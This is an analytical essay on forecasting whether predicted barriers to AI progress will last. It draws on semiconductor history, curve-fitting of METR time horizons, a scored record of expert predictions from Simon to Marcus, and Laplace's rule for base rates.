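The optical formula was right, but the forecasters filled it with the best values of their own day and treated those as fixed by physics too. Henderson argues that years of small improvements to one design had made such assumptions so familiar that the industry no longer noticed them. Someone assessing a barrier claim about AI can guard against this by listing every premise in the argument and asking what keeps each one true. For example, "Language models cannot learn after training" may only describe how companies currently run them. If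 so, it is a premise that could change, like the aperture of 0.167.

### How hard people have tried

We can learn little from how long a barrier has stood unless we know how much effort went into removing it. The British and American governments cut their support for AI research in the early 1970s, and Muehlhauser (2016), in a history of AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a leading textbook's account that money for neural-network research soon "dwindled to almost nothing" after *Perceptrons*. The seventeen years between the book and the success of backpropagation are therefore weak evidence that the problem was hard, because few people were working on it. Predicting a limit can make it last by discouraging work on removing it. In a study by Clayton Christensen that Henderson cites, disk-drive makers expected a component to reach its limit, so they moved their money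 to rival technologies and stopped improving it.

Something similar may be true of AI now. Alexander argues that the leading companies will not risk much on new designs while larger language models keep getting better. If he is right, the lack of a successful alternative is weak evidence that other designs would share the limits of language models.

Failure is stronger evidence that an obstacle will last when the spending was large and the reward for success was obvious. IBM alone put more than a billion dollars into X-ray lithography, but the masks proved fragile, and strong enough X-ray sources were almost too expensive to use. Meanwhile, the features that had to be printed got smaller. The first X-ray machines were meant to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 a replacement for optical machines had to reach 0.1. A forecaster who saw how little that spending had produced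 had good reason to expect X-rays to stay out of the factories for years, even though no law of physics ruled them out.

### Whether something else can do the job

When an input runs short or a method stops improving, people who want the result look for another way to get it, which is known as the principle of substitution. The obstacle holds back the result only to the extent that the alternatives are worse or more expensive. AI developers have found this with predicted limits on training data and on pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training.

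The end of Dennard scaling shows how a real limit and continued progress can go together. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor. Suppose the factor is 0.7, so that each transistor takes up half the area. The power it uses is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times (1/0.7) as often:

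0.7 × 0.7² × 1/0.7 = 0.49

Each transistor uses half the power in half the area. A chip of the same size could therefore hold twice as many transistors, run them 40% faster and give off no more heat.

This lasted until the mid-2000s, when leakage kept designers from lowering the voltage further. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. Lowering the voltage at which it switches on by about a tenth of a volt makes it leak roughly ten times as much, and thermal physics leaves little room to improve on that figure. With the voltage fixed, the calculation becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1/0.7 = 1. Each transistor now uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per unit of area doubles with every generation. To avoid this, designers largely stopped raising the frequency. Desktop processors went from about 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a more than hundredfold increase.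 Twenty years later, the fastest ran at about 6 gigahertz.

A forecaster who said in 2004 that clock speeds would stall was right about a lasting limit, but wrong if they also concluded that computing would stall. Manufacturers bypassed the barrier by putting several processors on each chip and developing specialised chips, including the graphics chips that now train AI.

But this required programmers to divide work among processors, and some work cannot be divided. If a tenth of a program's running time consists of steps that must run in sequence, the program can never run more than ten times as fast, however many processors share the rest. A forecaster who expects a substitute should ask what it requires, which tasks it does not suit and how long it will take to develop, and lengthen the timeline accordingly.

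A substitute technology also needs someone willing to pay for it. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander describes how three or four technologies, from propellers to ramjets, raised the airspeed record in turn, each taking over as the last one reached its limit. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody was willing to pay for the next step. Even a substitute that gets past the barrier may not replace the established technology. The lithography researcher Pease notes that electron beams drew lines finer than 0.1 micrometres in 1960 and lines of 0.01 micrometres in 1963, yet decades of costly programmes failed to displace optical machines. One lesson Pease draws is that a newcomer has to be ten times better than an established technology to replace it.

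### Whether performance below the pass mark improves

A barrier claim is judged only by whether models pass or fail a test, but their scores can show whether developers are getting closer. If the pass mark is 80%, yearly scores of 12%, 11% and 12% are all failures, and so are yearly scores of 12%, 35% and 58%. The rising scores point to a removable obstacle. The flat scores favour a lasting limit if the models were growing and their developers were trying to pass.

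Some tests hide this progress. Suppose an AI must get all twenty steps of a task right. At 80% reliability per step, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). At 90% it completes 12%, at 95% it's 36%, and at 98% it's 67%. An AI that goes from 60% to 80% per step has halved its error rate, but its score rises only from about 0% to 1%. Before treating a flat score near zero as a sign of a limit, a forecaster should look for a measure that gives partial credit.

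Rising scores can also be misleading. Processor speeds climbed steeply until shortly before they stalled. The date of the stall could not be predicted from the earlier speeds, but the physics of current leakage gave reason to expect one.

### Why an early curve does not show its ceiling

It is tempting to skip these checks and fit a curve to past progress to see where it levels off. The usual choice is a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts out almost exponential, is steepest halfway to its ceiling and then flattens. If something starts at 1 and at first nearly doubles each period, its size after *n* periods with a ceiling of C is:

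size = C / (1 + (C − 1) / 2ⁿ)

| Periods | Ceiling of 50 | Ceiling of 100 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 19.8 | 24.4 | 32 |
| 8 | 42 | 72 | 256 |

After three periods the three cases are within 15% of one another, but after eight, one is six times the size of another. An early measurement therefore gives a poor estimate of the ceiling. If the size after three periods is *x*, the ceiling is 7*x* / (8 − *x*). Suppose the true size is 7.5, so the ceiling is 105, and the measurement can be up to 5% too low or too high. A reading of 7.125 gives a ceiling of 57, and a reading of 7.875 gives 441. A reading of 8 gives no ceiling. This calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the initial growth rate exactly, and any uncertainty about that rate would make the estimate worse.

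METR makes the same point about its own data in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Fitting only the left side of a logistic curve can turn small differences in the data into "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. The measurement errors are also much larger than 5%. According to METR (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

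The scale used to measure progress can also change the shape of a trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Steady improvement would have looked like a spurt between 3 and 30 minutes and a slowdown after that.

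### A forecast that AI progress was flattening

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania published a forecast of this kind in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. METR had described these horizons as doubling about every seven months since 2019. On their fitted curve, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and had been slowing since.

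A logistic curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling, so this date implies a ceiling of twice the horizon at that time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released two months later. The ceiling would then be roughly 6 hours.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as the paper. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Lee gives the 95% confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours, so this result alone could not exclude a 6-hour ceiling. A March test of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview did exclude it, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026).

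The fit went wrong partly because Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves, which gives the few longest horizons nearly all the influence. METR fits the logarithms, so a doubling from 2 minutes to 4 counts as much as one from 2 hours to 4. The logistic curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. They also call continued exponential growth plausible and present their own curve as an alternative to it. A later version of the paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML, had a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

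Ge and colleagues' second model is more useful to a forecaster. It treats ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the later training in step-by-step reasoning, each with its own logistic curve. They prove that the product of several such curves, staggered in time, can look like one exponential until the last curve flattens. They estimate the steepest point of the curve as November 2024 for basic models and June 2026 for reasoning, and the model's forecast departs from METR's trend at about the start of July 2026. In the model, growth continues after that only if another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. They say they cannot tell from their data whether one will, so the forecaster still has to use the checks on missing ideas and substitutes.

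So far, the predicted plateau has not appeared on tasks that a computer can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The change of tasks makes it difficult to compare these results strictly with the February forecast, but the growth rate seems more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while one plausible error could change the horizons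 themselves by a factor of 2.3.

None of this rules out a ceiling. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four shapes of growth, one of which levels off, and finds that all four fit the data equally well. The later results ruled out a ceiling of 6 hours, but not higher ones. For a forecaster with no better information, Alexander again suggests Lindy's law. He counts about seven years of rapid progress, so the chance that the trend ends within the next two years is 2 / (7 + 2), or about 22%.

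Performance on one kind of task can also keep improving while another skill lags. METR's update included work that calls for judgement, such as designing new tests of AI, which METR's researchers assessed. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. A forecaster who thinks research judgement is the barrier needs scores over time on that kind of work, and the time horizon for software tasks cannot replace those scores.

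## What happened to the barriers predicted for AI

Most people who predicted barriers for AI gave no test, pass mark or date, so readers can score only some of the predictions. The fairest sample comes from lists made before anyone knew the outcomes, because collections made afterwards favour forecasts that turned out embarrassingly wrong, in either direction.

### Forty limits from 2019 and 2020

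In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about the limits of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Fifteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and the rest mostly in philosophy, mathematics, psychology and neuroscience. Cremer asked them, among other things, what deep learning would never be able to do, and published the resulting list of 40 limitations in 2021. The interviews ended just before OpenAI released GPT-3, the first of the very large language models, so the experts did not yet know what could be achieved just by making models larger.

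Seven topics from the interviews show how unevenly such a list can be scored.

| Topic | Possible test | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Ordinary prose with correct sentences | Fell by the end of 2022 at the latest |
| Variable binding (attaching a property to the right thing) | Lipstick on the fox, not on the astronaut | Fell for small scenes by June 2025 |
| Long-term planning | A software task that takes a person many hours | Fell for software; elsewhere it depends on the task |
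| Adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool the system) | Attackers try and fail | Stands; people can still trick language models into ignoring their instructions |
| Generalisation beyond the training data | None agreed, because people disagree about what counts as "beyond" | Disputed |
| Disentangled representations (separate internal codes for separate features) | No agreed measure | Cannot be scored |
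| Conscious perception | None | Cannot be scored |

These seven are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the other 33 have fallen. One reader who went back to the list in 2023 thought AI had already overcome most of the barriers on it. That is plausible for skills with an obvious test, but nobody could show whether it is true of conscious perception.

The experts' reasons are easier to judge in hindsight than the list. One pessimist had a hunch that deep learning "isn't going anywhere", because it needed well-defined tasks and large amounts of labelled data, meaning examples that people had marked with the right answer. Within a year or so, language models had removed the need for labelled data by learning from ordinary text. An optimist in the same interviews thought that training networks on code from GitHub, a site where programmers share software, was the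 kind of small step that could lead to superintelligence. Superintelligence has not arrived, but writing code has become one of the things AI does best.

Cremer warned against using the list to forecast more than a few years ahead, partly because the meaning of "deep learning" would change. Today's AI agents combine a neural network with web search, programming tools and sometimes a proof checker. A critic can therefore accept that an agent passed a test and still deny that deep learning passed it.

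### Gary Marcus's predictions

Marcus has made more public predictions about the limits of AI than almost anyone. In 2018 Marcus, in *Deep Learning*, listed ten concerns. Deep learning, he wrote:

- needs too much data
- transfers poorly to new problems
- has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as clauses within sentences
- struggles with open-ended inference
- is not transparent enough
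- makes little use of prior knowledge
- cannot by itself tell causation from correlation
- presumes a largely stable world
- gives answers that people often cannot fully trust
- is hard to engineer with

Marcus qualified nearly all of these statements with "thus far". They describe the systems of 2018 and set no date, so as written they are not barrier claims. He did predict that deep learning would need other techniques alongside it to reach AGI. The blog post *Deep learning* (2018) took him to mean that the whole field might be about to hit a wall.

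Poor transfer and weak open-ended inference are largely no longer barriers, since a single language model now drafts contracts, debugs software and explains a character's motives. Language models still need a lot of data, training on thousands of times more text than a person reads in a lifetime, and people still cannot fully trust their answers.

In January 2020 Marcus also published a set of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong and took the failures as a sign that the field should change course, according to a comment on *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. In March 2022 he published an essay in Nautilus titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", in which he stood by an older statement that deep learning techniques had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences".

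Marcus made a narrower claim in his later defences. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that companies had invested about half a trillion dollars in the idea that scaling (training larger models on more data) would produce AGI, and that it had not. In *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*, he added that models still did not reason reliably and that OpenAI had not managed to produce GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

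Nobody has reached AGI by enlarging models alone, so Marcus's prediction that scale would not be enough still stands. If by "hitting a wall" he meant that AI would stop improving, progress since 2022 has shown that he was wrong. He could answer that the improvement came from adding other techniques, as he had recommended in 2018. An agent that writes a proof and has a separate program check it resembles the hybrid he wanted. But a forecaster who moved AGI back by decades in response to the 2022 "wall" claim would have drawn the wrong lesson, because developers added those techniques within a few years.

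An attempt to score everything Marcus wrote has similar problems. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Goldblatt extracted 2,218 claims from 474 posts published from 2022 to 2026 and had two AI models, Claude and ChatGPT, judge them as of 2 March 2026. The results varied by subject. In a discussion copied on the website frontpage, Goldblatt reports that the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, and contradicted 41% of 63 claims that AI was a financial bubble. Goldblatt concluded that Marcus is good on specific technical faults, and that the evidence goes most strongly against his claims that deep learning is hitting a wall.

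The percentages are weak evidence. No human checked the verdicts, and Goldblatt concedes that the dataset records no reasons or sources for those behind the headline figures. Many entries aren't predictions, such as the "supported" claim that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand.

Another reader proposed linking the claims into chains, so that a true claim would count for less when it supported a false one. That would suit barrier claims well, because someone can be right many times that a model makes things up and still be wrong to conclude that progress will stop.

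Predictions of a market crash are harder to settle than technical ones, since a crash can always come later. So far, revenue is evidence against one. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with results over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July.

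### Computing power and training text

Some forecasters looked for barriers in the resources AI uses. In 2021, Neil Thompson and colleagues estimated how much more computing power a model needs to make fewer mistakes. In theory, improving performance by a factor of *k* takes at least *k*⁴ times as much computing. Past results on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, suggested a figure closer to *k*⁹, so halving the error rate would take 2⁹, or 512, times as much. They calculated that training a system with a 5% error rate would cost about 100 billion dollars.

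Nobody has spent that much on recognising photographs. The best published error rates were still around 8 or 9% in 2023, and developers had already turned to other tests. The calculation was never refuted, but the barrier it predicted did little to hold AI back. Companies found that the same money bought far more in language models, where a larger system gained many new abilities, not just a slightly better score on one test.

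Training text looked like a firmer limit, because people have written only a limited amount. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. They revised the forecast in 2024, because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be about as useful as books and papers, and models could benefit from training on the same text several times. They now estimated the stock at about 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

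The first date has passed without a halt in progress, and the second window has only just begun. The supply of text written by people is still finite, but this limit affects timelines much less than it seemed to in 2022, because developers now get much of their models' improvement from reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems, and a program or a judge rewards the successful attempts. The attempts become training material that no person had to write.

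### The slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that making models larger was improving them less than before. One headline from 12 November, which Metaculus displayed beside a question about mathematics, said that OpenAI was struggling to improve its next big model. The supposed barrier was in pretraining, where a model learns to predict text.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. In December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, one of the new reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, and the models can use more computing power on harder questions.

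Survey respondents forecast the best score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days and that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3 scored 24% a year before that date, already beating the median forecast of those who answered before o3. The previous best score was 2%.

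Scores on ARC-AGI, the visual logic puzzles, had looked even flatter. They rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many people concluded that real progress would take years. Then o3 scored about 76%. Under the checks described earlier, four years of nearly flat scores during rapid scaling would have pointed to a lasting limit. The flat scores were good evidence that more pretraining would not solve the puzzles, but not that every other method would fail.

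Developers bypassed the pretraining barrier about five weeks after the press reported it. It may not have been much of a barrier to begin with. In March 2025 Todd named four sources of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computing at the time of answering, and software that turns models into agents. In October 2026 he judged that all four were still working. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how its pretraining had improved over time.

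### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The widest gap between forecast and outcome is in the hardest problems in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem of that kind. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

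AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 replies. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) adds that the survey probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. People with access to unreleased models might have given earlier dates.

On 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, meaning that some quantity in the flow grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen, which an internal AI system produced. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that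 lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) covered the result the same day.

The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with an internal version of the company's model Claude. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that the first version was 17.4 million lines of Lean, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. According to Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge had steered the work towards a promising approach, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

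The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late. In the 2023 round of the survey, the median wait was 27 years, which points to 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. A year later, the predicted date had moved about four years further from the right answer.

Their answers are also hard to reconcile. In December 2024, the median researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but to take another twelve years to solve a problem like these. This suggests that the respondents were reacting to the problems' fame rather than working from one consistent picture of progress. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since people had also failed to solve the problems and a machine could be better than people without solving them.

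Other groups' forecasts were closer but still too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a median of 60% for the chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them at 81% and another quarter at only 30%, according to Sarma and colleagues. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave a 7% chance of success by December 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the result in July 2025, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

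Whether a barrier has fallen depends on the exact test. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge's guidance probably rules out the Riemann proof, and the Navier–Stokes proof would have to appear in a journal to count. A barrier that fell in September under the researchers' wording could therefore stand for another year or two under Metaculus' wording.

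These forecasts repeated an earlier mistake of underestimating AI progress. In 2021, professional forecasters expected AI to score about 13% on MATH, a set of math competition problems for school pupils, by June 2022, but the best model scored 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that forecasters underestimated progress again in the follow-up contest for 2023, and that experts underestimated it even more. In mid-2022, respondents to an AI Impacts survey thought AI was still years from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT, which could write one, came out that November.

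A program such as Lean can check at once whether a mathematical proof is correct, an advantage most work lacks. Developers can train models on the results, and a model can discard millions of failed attempts without a person reading any of them. Physical work can't be checked as easily. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher expected a robot to wire a new house in 17 years and AI to solve a Millennium problem in 27. The mathematics came first, and no robot is known to have wired a house.

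### Radiology and driving

In 2016 Hinton, who had helped to popularise backpropagation, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed.

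The Ledger's label for it is "Radiologists obsolete", which goes beyond what Hinton first said. AI can match specialists at reading some kinds of scan, but radiologists also choose which scans to make, compare them with a patient's history, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. Hospitals gave AI to radiologists as a tool. In May 2025, the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

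A student who followed the advice in 2016 would have avoided a profession that is now short of people. The mistake was to treat a prediction about one task as a prediction about the whole job.

Forecasts of driverless cars have been wrong in both directions. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over. They found it hard to imagine anyone writing down the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic. Six years later, Google announced that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles with a person ready to take control. Engineers had given the cars detailed maps, laser sensors and programs that learned from data, instead of writing down all the rules.

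Predictions then became more optimistic. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo, Google's sister company, had opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area, and it expanded city by city.

The driving barrier predicted in 2004 fell after 6 years if an experimental car with a supervisor counts, or after 16 if the car must carry paying passengers without one. It still stands if the car must be able to drive anywhere a person can. Ten of the 16 years came after the first success. A demonstration requires a car to handle ordinary traffic, while a commercial service must also handle events that an individual driver may meet once in a lifetime, and a single failure can kill someone.

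### Reliability and whole jobs

Marcus's complaint that people cannot fully trust deep learning's answers is eight years old and still true. It can stay true as long as AI makes any mistakes, so a forecaster has to choose a success rate and measure what AI can do at that rate. METR publishes time horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%. Todd reports that most forecasters expected the 80% horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. At about the same time, METR's estimate of the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore cut the length of the tasks to a fifth or less.

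Reliability is improving faster than most forecasters expected, but unreliability still limits what AI can do alone. An employee who failed at one three-hour task in five would need constant checking. Many employers would want 99% reliability, but there is no standard time horizon for that level, partly because measuring it takes a very large number of tasks.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of the same name, comes closer to paid work. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often evaluators judged the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

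An increase from 2.5% to 41.3% is about four doublings in thirteen months. Todd admits he misread this kind of growth in other benchmarks. He treated gains at the bottom of the scale as minor, when going from 2% to 4% was as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. The 2.5% had looked like evidence that whole projects were far out of reach, though nobody attached a date to that conclusion. Clients would still have reason to reject more than half of the best agent's work, and leading models differ widely, so a single figure depends heavily on which one is tested.

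In a harder test published the same month, Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own research, using the standard it expects of an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, but each piece of work fell short somewhere. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

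The freelance projects came with a client's instructions and a finished example for comparison, whereas Epoch's staff have to decide for themselves what is worth finding out. If the end milestone is AI that can run a research project, Epoch's result is better evidence of how much progress is still needed, although it comes from one organisation's tasks, marked by its own staff. A forecaster would learn most if the same test were repeated in 2027 with the same standard.

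The wider economy has changed slowly so far. Todd and most other forecasters predicted that AI would have no large effect on output or employment by now, and he thinks they were right.

### Predictions that nothing stood in the way

AI researchers have also predicted milestones that did not arrive on time. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) collects several of these predictions from the field's founders. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky forecast that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. In 1988 Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, was confident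 that there would be humanlike computers by around 2010.

The archive includes only failed forecasts, so it cannot show how often such forecasts succeed, but it shows how large the errors were. Simon's deadline for machines to do all human work passed 41 years ago, and they still cannot do it. Early successes with logic puzzles and games had made the remaining problems look similar, but seeing, moving and understanding ordinary language, which no one had yet tried at scale, turned out to be far harder for the programs of the time.

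Recent optimists have done better, though not by every count. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed. One was Hinton's. The other three were that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code, AI agents would join the workforce, and AI would be smarter than any human. The one correct prediction was that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Google DeepMind's model did in 2025. However, the Ledger chooses the most prominent predictions, which tend to be extreme.

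Todd measures how late forecasts were instead of counting misses, and judges them less harshly. Developments that the heads of AI companies predicted within six months typically took six to eighteen months. These recent forecasts were therefore typically up to a year late, whereas Simon and Newell were almost three decades late.

### The record

In this table, "years to fall" is the time from the date of the claim to the first time an AI passed the test. Where the test was loosely defined, the outcome includes the interpretation used.

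| Claim | Year | Test | Outcome by December 2026 | Years to fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion by 1968 (Simon and Newell) | 1958 | Beat the world champion | Fell in 1997, 29 years late | 39 |
| Machines do any human work by 1985 (Simon) | 1965 | Every job | Not reached | Over 61 |
| Driving in traffic is too complex for rules (Levy and Murnane) | 2004 | Drive on public roads | Fell in 2010 with a supervisor; in 2020 without one, in one area | 6 or 16 |
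| AI outdoes radiologists by 2021, or 2026 at the latest (Hinton) | 2016 | Hospitals no longer need radiologists | Not reached | Over 10 |
| Answers cannot be fully trusted (Marcus) | 2018 | No pass mark | Stands; 80% success on 3-hour software tasks | Over 8 |
| Networks cannot handle grammar (Cremer's experts) | 2019–20 | Correct ordinary prose | Fell by the end of 2022 | 3 at most |
| A 5% error rate on ImageNet costs $100 billion (Thompson and colleagues) | 2021 | Reach 5% for less | No published pass; bypassed | Over 5 |
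| Deep learning is hitting a wall (Marcus) | 2022 | None stated | Disconfirmed if it meant that AI would stop improving | Cannot be dated |
| Image generators cannot combine details correctly (Vitor) | 2022 | Five prompts | Fell by June 2025 | 3 at most |
| High-quality text runs out before 2026 (Villalobos and colleagues) | 2022 | Progress slows for lack of text | Bypassed; later estimate is 2026 to 2032 | Cannot be dated |
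| Theorems fit for top journals in 22 years (median researcher) | 2023 | AI proves one | Fell by September 2026, about 19 years early | 3 |
| Pretraining has stalled (press reports) | 2024 | Leading models stop improving | Bypassed in December 2024 | About 0.1 to bypass |
| Millennium-type problem in about 2054 (median researcher) | 2024 | AI solves one | Fell in September 2026, about 28 years early | 1.75 |
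| Whole freelance projects (no dated claim) | 2025 | Remote Labor Index, no pass mark | From 2.5% to 41.3% | Below half after 1 year |

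## Using the record to set a starting probability

A forecaster can base the starting probability for a new barrier claim on how often earlier barriers fell. The real outcomes are too few and too mixed to count directly, since some claims predicted failure, others predicted success, and several had no test. Hypothetical records show the method more clearly, and a forecaster can later replace them with real ones.

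### The simple count

Suppose a forecaster has a list of 16 barriers (invented), has watched each for at least five years, and finds that 12 fell within five years. The raw share is 75%. A more cautious estimate comes from a formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century:

chance that the next barrier falls = (falls + 1) / (cases + 2) = 13 / 18 = 72%

The formula in effect adds two imaginary barriers to the record, one that fell and one that held. This matters most when the record is short. If the record contains only one barrier, and it fell, the formula gives a probability of 2/3 that the next one will fall, instead of 100%.

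A line from 0 to 1 can illustrate why it works. Each barrier sits on the line according to its difficulty, and a mark shows the greatest difficulty that AI can overcome in five years. The forecaster doesn't know where the mark is and treats every position as equally likely. The 16 barriers and the mark divide the line into 18 gaps. Twelve barriers lie below the mark, so 13 of the gaps do too. A new barrier of unknown difficulty is equally likely to land in any gap, so its chance of landing below the mark is 13 in 18.

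The 72% is an average over many possible fall rates. On the same assumptions, there is an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 58% and 85%.

The formula suits someone who knows nothing relevant except the count. Laplace used it to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, and added that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident than the count suggests. Similarly, a forecaster who knows of a theorem that rules out passing a test should ignore the 72%.

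### Barriers that fall together

The count treats each outcome as separate evidence, but one invention can remove many barriers at once. Levermore (2023) checked 32 milestones that AI researchers had forecast in a 2016 survey, from folding laundry to winning at poker, and judged that AI had reached ten of them by February 2023. Five of the ten were writing Python code, explaining moves in a game, and answering three kinds of question. A large language model can attempt all five, so half the successes may come from one line of research.

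Suppose the invented record has a similar pattern. Larger language models removed six of the 12 fallen barriers, reinforcement learning removed three, better image generators two, and cheaper sensors one. Of the four barriers that held, two needed a nimble robot hand and two needed a way for AI to learn on the job. The 16 outcomes then reflect only six developments, of which four arrived:

(4 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 62.5%, or about 63%

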